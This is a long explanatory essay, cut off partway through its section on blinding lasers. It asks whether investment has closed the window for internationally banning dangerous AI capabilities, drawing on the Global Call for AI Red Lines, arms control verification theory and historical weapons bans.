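# Whether the pre-investment window for banning dangerous AI capabilities has closed

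## The argument that the time for banning has passed

Governments have banned or restricted weapons such as biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions by treaty. For more than a decade, diplomats, scientists and campaigners have discussed similar prohibitions for artificial intelligence. Some proposals concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Others concern autonomous self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself on other computers without human authorisation, or superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. An agreed prohibition on a specific AI behaviour, use or capability is called a red line.

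Many advocates of banning dangerous AI capabilities believe that bans are easier to secure in the pre-investment window, the period before armed forces or companies have committed money to a capability and have much to lose. For AI, that window appears to have closed, because armed forces already spend heavily on it and companies spend even more. But some of the capabilities campaigners want to ban do not exist yet, and others may emerge in AI systems without anyone having funded their development.

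### What campaigners mean by early

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, argued for early action in advocacy prepared for an arms control conference in November 2026. It cited blinding laser weapons, which governments prohibited before their use became widespread. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC wrote that the risks of autonomous weapons will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed them widely. It also wrote that these weapons are already here and spreading fast. So the ICRC counts a ban as early if it precedes wide deployment, even when armies have been paying for the weapons for years. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to limit the rest.

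Campaigners have put more emphasis on money. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which does not set out ICRC policy, describes their reasoning after a round of UN talks. They wanted to act before major powers put even more time, expertise and money into the technology, because rules would be harder, perhaps impossible, to get once the weapons became entrenched. As "even more" implies, the major powers had already begun to invest, and the campaigners argued that each further year of spending would make rules harder to get. This is a weaker claim than saying that the window closes with the first investment.

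The post connects the worry with a problem David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people could control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. The post proposes aiming for a "viability window", when a battle-ready version looks imminent but nobody has fielded one. The prospect of a rush to buy then gives hesitant governments a reason to sign, which a distant possibility does not.

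Kumst, in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, wants governments to step in much sooner. The German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment and several peace research institutes developed the idea of preventive arms control in the late 1990s. Boards of scientists would monitor civilian and military laboratories, identify research that could lead to weapons, and estimate how close it is to completion. They would then weigh the likely dangers against the armed forces' legitimate interest in better equipment, before officers want the weapon and rivals have reasons to copy it. If an army has funded a weapon for ten years without fielding it, a ban would be late by Kumst's standard, possibly ideally timed by the blog post's, and comfortably early by the ICRC's.

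### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual debate, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

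More than 200 people and 50 organisations backed the appeal at its launch on 22 September, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that they included ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had each backed an earlier appeal about AI risk but did not join this one, which, as eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* pointed out, asks for binding rules. The list has since grown to over 300 people and 90 organisations, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese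 model developer Z.ai.

The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They do give ten examples. Six concern uses:

- AI control of nuclear launch decisions
- killing by weapons without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing an AI system off as a human
- sexual abuse material and manipulation aimed at children
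- superhuman persuasion of large populations

The other four concern what the systems themselves can do:

- attack critical infrastructure
- help someone make weapons of mass destruction
- replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation
- keep running after humans have lost control of them

Superintelligence as such is not among the ten.

The end-of-2026 deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the organisers would have settled for either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes the red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments that launches negotiations on a treaty. Meanwhile, on 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would convene states when AI capabilities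 cross agreed thresholds. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Two days later, the Global Call's organisers and a third group wrote in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that more than 27 heads of state and government supported the call. They welcomed it, recalled their own deadline and asked governments to open negotiations on thresholds immediately.

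There is still no agreement on actual limits. In November six countries and ten AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that promises shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but contains no shared risk limits. CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). President Trump had already told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a framework to manage AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026; Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline,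 which governments will almost certainly miss.

A missed deadline is weak evidence that the window has closed. The organisers chose 2026 because they expected the technical and political room for action to shrink over time, and did not tie the date to any level of spending. Trump objected to international control in general, so his objection would apply equally to a capability that had received no investment.

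### The argument in premises

The case for "too late" takes the campaigners' claim about timing and turns it against them:

1. Bans succeed before investment and rarely after it.
2. Armed forces and companies have invested heavily in AI.
3. Investment in AI is investment in the capabilities that people want to ban.
4. So it is too late to ban those capabilities.

Premise 1 is a claim about history. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2; the US military, for example, has been paying for Project Maven, which applies AI to drone footage, since 2017. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it looks like a truism. It has some support in older writing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because it is a general-purpose enabling technology with many applications, and that arms control works better where there are clear lines.

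The standard reply is to dispute premise 3. The money has gone into AI at large, while many of the specific capabilities remain undeveloped, so no general or shareholder can be attached to them yet. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position of this sort, arguing that governments can still preserve the option of restraining AI if they act soon, and in particular before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Such a model could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. On this account, some of the spending also makes regulation easier. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the high-end chips, so governments could find and monitor the hardware.

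Other people think a ban would come too soon. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers were divided on whether red lines for AI that does AI research would work, and even supporters saw difficulties. One feared that lines set too early would handicap beneficial development. Another said that the more concrete a line is, the less closely it matches the abstract risk that prompted it, a drafting problem that seems harder to fix. For example, a strict reading of "self-improvement" might include ordinary software that optimises other software. The 2019 blog post raises a similar worry about weapons, that early rules may not fit if the technology develops in an unexpected direction.

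How serious this is depends on what is being banned. A red line against an AI system "seeking power" is hard to test, because a system that gathers computing resources for a harmless task may look the same as one that gathers them for a harmful one. An AI system copying itself to another computer is an identifiable act, and *AI governance through global red lines* treats this as easier to define than seeking power. Advice on weapons of mass destruction falls in between, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intentions and knowledge.

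*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues against waiting. It holds that because the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, governments should set conservative limits and stop before anyone trains the dangerous system. This answers the complaint about timing better than the complaint about drafting, because a conservative limit still has to apply to something measurable. Treaty proposals of this kind usually limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is measurable but only an indirect measure of the capabilities people fear.

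### Four thresholds and two kinds of money

"Before investment" conflates four events that can happen years apart. A capability first exists when somebody has a system that can perform it, even if only in a laboratory. The first dedicated investment comes when somebody spends money to obtain that particular capability. First use comes when somebody uses it outside a test. Reliance begins when plans, jobs or revenue depend on the capability, so that giving it up would cause an immediate loss. A ban can come before some of these events and after others. When governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, some armed forces already had access to such weapons, as Kumst notes, but nobody had deployed them on a battlefield. The ban therefore came after the capability existed and probably after the first dedicated investment, but before use and reliance.

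Dedicated investment, such as an army's order for a weapon and the factory that makes it, differs from general investment, which is money spent on chips, data centres and broadly capable models. General investment may produce particular capabilities that nobody planned. Premise 1 is plausible because of dedicated investment, while Premise 2 is strongest for general investment, where the largest sums are. A single contract often involves both. According to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War in early 2026 and would not drop the terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The company was willing to sell its AI to the armed forces, but not for those two purposes.

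A capability ban prohibits building a system able to do something, whether or not anyone ever uses it. A use ban prohibits deploying a system or doing a certain thing with it, but leaves the ability lawful. Campaigners make a similar distinction between unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, and unacceptable behaviours, which are things an AI system must not do even on request. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues expect governments to enforce limits on uses mainly through penalties afterwards, and limits on behaviours partly through design requirements beforehand. But a rule about behaviour need not be a capability ban. A system that could copy itself but reliably refrained would comply with a rule against copying and break a rule against being able to copy.

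By this test, most of the Global Call's examples are use bans. The organisers list the lines on cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, but word them as limits on release or deployment. Only two of the ten lines, those on self-replication and on systems that humans cannot shut down, cover development. National rules also tend to target use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including the European Union, and finds that prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

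A ban on a use of AI can come later than a ban on a capability and still be in time. Governments could forbid AI to launch nuclear weapons long after it had become able to do so, and the ban would still be early if no armed force had handed over the decision. A capability ban adopted after the capability exists is too late to prevent it, so its supporters must find and destroy the systems that have it or make sure that nobody builds such systems again.

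### A capability nobody ordered

Suppose a company trains a general model to write software and answer questions. Some weeks later, its testers discover that the model can identify the author of an unsigned letter from the style alone, if the author has published something elsewhere. Nobody asked for this skill, which the model learned from the same text as all its others. Dissidents and journalists' sources have good reason to fear it, and several governments propose a ban.

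The ban comes after the skill has appeared but before any dedicated investment in it. The company spent nothing specifically to get the skill, and its costs would have been the same without it. Nobody has used the skill outside a test, and nobody's plans, jobs or revenue depend on it.

The sequence is also unusual for arms control. An army that orders a weapon pays for it years before receiving it, and the budget can give opponents some notice. Here the capability came first, without notice. Dedicated investment might come last, after a police force has tried the model on a threatening letter and a start-up has built a product around it. The viability window in the 2019 blog post depends on people seeing a weapon coming before it is finished, but there was no sign of this capability until testers found it by accident.

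If "investment" in premise 1 means dedicated investment, the window is open, and the billions invested in the company's data centres are irrelevant. If it also includes general investment, the window closed before the skill existed or anyone had thought of it, and it closed at the same time for every other skill a general model might turn out to have. For AI, the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which takes it from the first result to the second. Without that premise, someone could accept that bans rarely succeed after investment, accept every figure about AI spending, and still expect the ban on unmasking letter-writers to succeed.

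The argument is partly right. General investment does produce capabilities: as Schwab and colleagues put it, they are established when a developer trains a model, and every system built on top inherits them. But investment obstructs a ban because investors stand to lose by it, and the company in the example may have little to lose. The size of its loss depends on the kind of ban and on whether engineers can separate the skill from the rest of the model. Under a use ban, the company loses only one possible product. A capability ban forbids it to have a model that can do the unmasking at all. If engineers can remove the skill cheaply, the loss is still small. If the skill is inseparable from the general ability with prose that makes the model worth paying for, the company has to scrap the model and stop training others like it. Everyone with money in the business then has a reason to oppose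 the ban, even though none of them invested in that skill specifically.

For current language models, the evidence on separation mostly favours the pessimists. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that developers probably cannot prove that many of their systems will stay behind a red line. The systems' inner workings are opaque, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards and can bring back skills that were hidden rather than removed. However, some companies have said in their safety policies that they would accept a loss of this kind. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyberattack capability until adequate safeguards exist. This is modest evidence, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy when it would have to take the loss, but it does show that general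 investors may not keep opposing every capability ban.

Whether a dangerous model already exists may matter more than how much has been invested in it. Barnett rates a range of developments by how hard they would be to reverse. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because other states could not verify that its owner had deleted every copy. The weights of the top open models, the numbers that make up a trained system, take up about a terabyte. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors, while running it takes only a few in a single cluster. These ratings are one author's judgement. If they are roughly right, a ban on a dangerous capability that nobody planned has to come before the training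 run that produces it. At that point the capability has no investors to defend it, but the people drafting the ban may not know what to name.

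## Why investment makes a ban harder

Investment can make a ban harder only by changing what governments want or what they can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the treaty on cluster munitions. They concluded that success depends on whether control is desirable and whether it is feasible. Control is desirable when a weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to political or military stability. Control is feasible when states can agree on a clear limit, comply with it and check whether others do, and it is easier when few states have to join. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but the nuclear powers have kept them because they give a decisive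 advantage.

### What the money changes

Before anyone has built a weapon, governments can only guess how useful it will be. Tests and exercises provide evidence, and a government that learns the weapon works has more to give up by banning it. Spending can also inflate a weapon's reputation without such evidence, because officials who want a large budget have to promise large results. Scharre and Lamberth see hype as an obstacle to controlling AI in particular, because armed forces consider the technology game-changing, sometimes far more than their spending on it would suggest, and so hesitate to rule out any use of it.

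A programme also creates people who would lose from a ban. Officers build careers on it, contractors hire staff for it, and legislators want to keep its factories in their districts. These people know what a ban would take from them, while the people it would protect may never learn that it protected them. Scharre and Lamberth think a ban can be easier before a weapon exists, partly because the weapon does not yet have such advocates inside the armed forces.

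Armed forces that invest in a weapon later come to rely on it, which makes a ban harder still. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, drew on her own study of weapons bans and one by the legal scholar Sean Watts to list twelve traits that favour a ban's success. Two of these are that armed forces have not yet integrated the weapon and that they have other means to a similar end. Reliance weakens both, because an army that trusts its new weapon stops maintaining the old one. When Crootof applied the list to autonomous weapons, she found that only civil society activism favoured a ban.

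States rarely invest equally, so spending also produces leaders with an advantage to protect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers a mild agreement under which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs and let each other monitor them, without stopping any. Even this agreement is attractive only if neither side expects a small lead to last. If a big enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, a state that is behind may welcome warning of its rival's training runs, but the leader has no reason to give it.

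Finally, investment in research produces knowledge that no treaty can remove. It spreads as experts change employers and publish results, which makes a secret programme cheaper and quicker and enables more states to run one. According to *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2021), the power to influence how people use a new technology tends to decline significantly once the technology is cheap and widely available.

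These changes happen at different times. A capability gains advocates with the first investment dedicated to it, but reliance on it may take another decade to develop. Knowledge can spread through general AI investment alone, because engineers who learn to train one large model have learned most of what they need to train another, whatever its capabilities.

### Money already spent

Past spending is not in itself a reason to refuse a ban. Suppose an army has spent $9 billion on a missile and needs another $1 billion to finish it. The $9 billion is gone whether or not the government signs a treaty. If the finished missile would be worth $4 billion to the army, a ban costs it $3 billion, and the loss would be the same if an ally had paid for all the earlier work. If the missile would be worth only $500 million, the army should abandon it even without a treaty. Similarly, a ban can cost a company's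 shareholders future sales but not the money the company has already spent.

The $9 billion already spent still matters indirectly. At the outset, the army would have paid $10 billion for a missile worth $4 billion, so a ban would have left it better off. With only $1 billion left to pay, the missile is worth finishing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, count the money that states save by not arming among the gains that make a deal possible. A late agreement therefore has less to offer, because it can save only the costs still to come.

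Officials may also keep a programme going because cancelling it would expose the waste. Money already spent is not a sound financial reason to continue, but cancelling would still embarrass the minister responsible, which makes stopping politically harder.

### A condition for accepting a ban

A simple condition, an illustration made for this text, puts these considerations together. A state accepts a ban when

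G > U + C + R

where G is the harm it avoids because the ban binds its rivals, U is the value of having the capability itself, C is the political cost of stopping, and R is the expected loss from cheating that it fails to detect. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | G | U | C | R | U + C + R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before investment | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Accept |
| After investment | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Refuse |
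| The weapon disappoints | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | Accept |
| A disaster occurs | 13 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 12 | Accept |

Before investment, the state would accept a ban, giving up something worth 4 (U) and running a risk of 3 to avoid a harm of 10 (G). Then the tests go well and plans start to depend on the weapon, so U rises to 6. The programme also gains defenders, which raises C to 3, and the state now refuses the ban. If the weapon fails in the field instead, U drops to 1 and the state accepts, although it has spent the money and the defenders are still there. In the last row, the weapon works, but a disaster has shown how much damage it could do in a rival's hands. This raises G to 13, just enough for the state to accept.

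That last margin is thin. If knowledge of how to build the weapon had spread in the meantime and raised R from 3 to 4, the two sides would be equal and the state would still refuse. A late ban may therefore require a larger disaster than an early ban would.

The condition also has to hold for every state whose participation matters. A leading state tends to have a high U, and a low G because its rivals' versions are worse. For leaders and laggards alike, G depends on whether the ban restrains others. Scharre and Lamberth find that states have kept to their agreements because they feared retaliation in kind, and that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on its success.

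Adding the terms is a simplification because they are not independent. A more valuable weapon gives rivals more reason to cheat, so U and R tend to rise together.

### How investment can help a ban

Diplomats can write a much better rule for a weapon they have seen. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions depend on detailed definitions. Scharre and Lamberth think states can write such definitions for existing weapons but probably not for new ones, because they would have to predict how those weapons will develop. In 1899, for example, delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but Germany later released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules made in advance work better when they address a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details. The ban on blinding lasers did this, and it also helped that governments, as Crootof notes, knew precisely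 which capability they were giving up.

Experience with the technology may help less for autonomous weapons. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes lethal autonomy as a feature that engineers can add to many weapons, perhaps all, sometimes with a few lines of code. It predicts that states will demand a definition that excludes weapons they already have. Investment may help diplomats see how to define a ban, but it may also give their governments a reason to choose a definition that exempts their own weapons.

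Investment can also make a ban easier by revealing that a weapon works poorly, which nobody can discover while it is only a proposal (third row of the table). Most successful bans have been on weapons that were not especially effective. Campaigners cannot plan on such a discovery, however, because it depends on luck.

A state that falls behind also gains a motive for a ban that it lacked when nobody had started. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies three reasons for negotiating: to disarm, to make war less likely and to gain an advantage. Governments have usually pursued several at once. Coe and Vaynman cite the same paper for the observation that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of arming in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

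In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international rules because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and because it intends to cheat while the United States complies. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. Being behind does explain why a government would want a limit, but it is little evidence that the government would break one. Their argument better explains why the leader would refuse a limit. A laggard's support is of little use unless the leader also fears something, such as losing a narrow lead or being harmed by its own technology.

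### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman ask why inspectors so often have not removed the risk of cheating, R in the condition above. Arming is expensive, and rivals could save the money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they don't, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman argue that agreement is difficult because inspectors also see things other than compliance.

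In their model, one state may arm and another watches. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. The first state keeps to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

On the left, S is the value both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. The bracketed expression is the chance that a cheat loses this reward, either because the weapon works and everyone finds out or because the watcher notices the attempt. On the right, W is what conflict would be worth to the cheat once it had the weapon, V is what it would get if punished without the weapon, and δ discounts the future. Cheating is tempting when it is likely to succeed, the weapon would make a large difference, and little of the investment remains to be made.

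Admitting inspectors raises τ. If that were their only effect, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation. But inspectors may also discover a state's weaknesses, which would help its rival attack or outbuild it. A deal is therefore impossible when reassuring the rival requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow.

The study's historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could produce, and Britain opposed inspections that would have revealed how empty its military stores were. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because the offices and palaces they wanted to search also held secrets about Saddam Hussein's personal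 security. The arms races in the study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, which makes the problem important but does not prove that inspection was the decisive obstacle in each failed negotiation.

In the model, knowledge also matters because a state with skilled engineers is more likely to succeed quickly in secret (a higher λ), so its rivals need to watch it more closely. Iraq, for example, still had its weapons scientists after it had lost its weapons. But Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. A cap may therefore be easier to police than a ban when a capability is already widespread.

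Daley applies the argument to AI. Large data centres are easy to find, but the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Records that show whether a training run stayed within a limit could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work. Better analysis of these records would help detect violations but also expose more secrets. The inspected state would then offer less data, the other side would have more doubts, and domestic opponents could use those doubts to demand more access. How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963, talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed with the Soviet Union offering three inspections a year and the United States asking for seven.

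Engineers may be able to ease this problem. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a comparable approach for AI, combining special-purpose verification hardware with a jointly checked data centre that can run computations without exposing private information. According to the paper, verification of AI in data centres is possible within a few years, given serious effort, but detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes more modestly from past arms control that AI rules are most feasible when they rely on less intrusive compliance measures.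 Such measures would be easier to accept but would leave more of R in place.

### When civilian and military uses overlap

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make inspection hardest. Nearly all military technology is related to civilian technology, so the paper compares 24 technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how much an inspector might learn beyond what the inspection is meant to check.

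| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones: hardly any agreements |

"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is widely used in both sectors. States need close inspection to detect violations, but won't allow it because it would reveal too much about their other capabilities. The only agreement in this zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

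Technologies can move into the dead zone. When governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, satellites had few uses and American intelligence could tell what Soviet ones were for. During the 1970s, armed forces and businesses found many more uses for space, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. This is good evidence that the window for a ban can close, and much of the investment that closed it went into useful space technology rather than the weapons under discussion.

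Missiles may be a counterexample, because further investment may have made them easier to limit. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in hardened silos and larger space rockets were launched from well-known pads, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe respond that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, and that the decisive change was in the rockets. If they are right, further military investment helped by making missiles more distinct from civilian rockets.

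Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to follow the pattern of satellites. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in its code, and AI is spreading into so many other technologies that inspecting one system could expose many others. They foresee "insurmountable challenges" for controls on AI capabilities and suggest managing behaviour instead, accepting that states could respond only after the damage was done. This favours bans on use over bans on capabilities. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, they later proposed that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. The cartel would in effect try to create deliberately the distinction between military and civilian systems that emerged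 without such a plan for rockets.

States could also ban every use of a technology instead of trying to tell the uses apart. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the cost to the economy might have been too high for any government to accept. Violations of a limit on all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, would also be easy to spot, but the economic cost might again be too high. General investment increases the cost of this kind of ban, which is the easiest to check, as more businesses come to depend on new models.

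Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful than the dead zone would suggest, provided that negotiators target particular applications. Banning all AI from war would be like banning all industrial technology from war in the nineteenth century, but states did restrict some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets. Inspecting software is a weak way to verify compliance, because its owner can update it after the inspectors leave. States could instead restrict physical features, such as by banning all small armed drones regardless of their software. They could also set rules for visible behaviour, such as how unmanned ships act near other vessels, or control AI chips.

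None of these methods would help much with a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth doubt that an adversary could observe whether anyone was complying with such a ban. Even a ban that comes before anyone uses or relies on the capability can fail on R.

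## What earlier weapons bans show about timing

The claim that bans succeed before investment but rarely afterwards is based on few cases, because governments have seldom tried to ban a weapon before armies used it. *A matter of time* (Renic and Percy, 2025) examines some of these attempts to find out whether and how the timing of a rule matters. It studies ex ante regulation, meaning rules for a weapon that does not yet exist or that nobody has used extensively in battle. This definition depends on use, not investment, so a ban would still be ex ante if an army had spent twenty years developing the weapon but had hardly used it.

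Renic and Percy chose three cases: the ban on explosive bullets in 1868, the limits on bombing from the air that began in 1899, and the ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995. The cases differ in period, stage of arms control, type of weapon, and perceived success. They conclude that early rules have value even when they fail at first, because later diplomats can build on them. Whether the cases support the claim about investment depends on how much money armed forces had committed when governments signed.

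### Explosive bullets

Engineers first designed explosive bullets to hit ammunition wagons, and the early versions exploded only against a hard surface. By 1867, some bullets also exploded on contact with softer targets, such as a human body, and caused terrible wounds. The Russian government offered to give them up if others did the same. In 1868, at a conference it had called in St Petersburg, 19 European states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Heavier shells remained lawful. Peters notes in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the heavier shells were no less lethal, but delegates thought the lighter projectiles caused excessive injury.

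The weapon therefore existed, and somebody had paid to develop it, but no army depended on it. Russia may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting it widely. Explosive bullets had some military value, and Britain, which relied on technology to compensate for a small army, secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between the signatories. The signatories were all European, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonial wars, where it most expected to want them.

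A new bullet later exposed a gap in the 1868 declaration. The British army's Lee-Enfield rifle made small wounds that seldom killed at once, so a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded inside the body. When members of Parliament questioned their legality in 1898, the government replied that the bullets did not explode. It had more trouble answering the charge that they violated the declaration's spirit.

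At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments banned expanding bullets over British objections. Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, argued that a wounded European would stop fighting but that "a savage" would keep charging. The president of the commission on the bullets replied that Britain had accepted similar language at St Petersburg. Britain gave way in 1907 because it feared for its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet.

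Renic and Percy see the first ban as exerting a "gravitational pull" on the second, and the exchange between Ardagh and the president supports this view. The second ban came late, when Britain was already manufacturing the bullets and using them in colonial wars, yet Britain still gave them up. The early ban was valuable partly because it made a later one possible, and the simple version of the investment argument does not account for this.

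Neither ban was purely humanitarian. Several delegations supported the ban on expanding bullets because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Lena Trabucco writes in a Hoover Institution essay that enforcement was weak and that many colonial powers claimed this ban, too, covered only wars among Europeans.

### Bombing from balloons

The 1899 conference also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons. Balloons were an old technology, and France had disbanded a military balloon corps as early as 1799. But nobody could aim well from one, so armed forces were giving up very little. Delegates set a time limit because they expected a more accurate, steerable airship soon. In 1910, the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed the agreement to how little progress anyone had made with aircraft as weapons.

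By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the aeroplane had been invented. France, Germany and Italy opposed extending the 1899 ban, and Kuhn attributed this mainly to the lead each had gained in aeronautics. Britain had refused to ratify the ban in 1899, when one of its senior commanders hoped that bombs dropped from balloons could make up for a small army. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it wanted the ban extended.

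The conference adopted a new declaration, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the old one, did not ratify it. Watts observes in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015) that the declaration is technically still in force and has never significantly restricted bombing. The first successful bombing from an aeroplane was in November 1911, during Italy's war with Turkey. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

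Governments banned bombing from the air in 1899, when almost no money had gone into it, yet the ban collapsed at its first renewal. That is hard to reconcile with the view that investment decides whether a ban succeeds. The expiry date contributed, because it made governments reconsider just as the technology was becoming attractive. A permanent ban might have lasted longer, or the same governments might have ignored it.

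Governments kept trying to restrict aerial bombing. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules against bombing intended to terrorise civilians, but no government formally adopted them. The disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934 rejected an American proposal to abolish all bombers, partly because civil aircraft could have been used in their place. Governments did not formally agree on rules for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977.

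Renic and Percy argue that the failures still helped. In 1915, France justified an air raid on German factories by saying that they made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated those rules as customary law in judging the atomic bombings. These episodes show that the idea of limiting bombing survived two world wars, but they are much weaker evidence that it protected anyone during those wars. The rules of 1977 came 78 years after the balloon ban.

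### Blinding lasers

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that governments declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Most of the others knew nothing about them and thought they were science fiction. Peters reports that American manufacturers had already begun developing laser weapons under military contracts in 1975 and 1976. The conference only asked governments to take care when developing new weapons.

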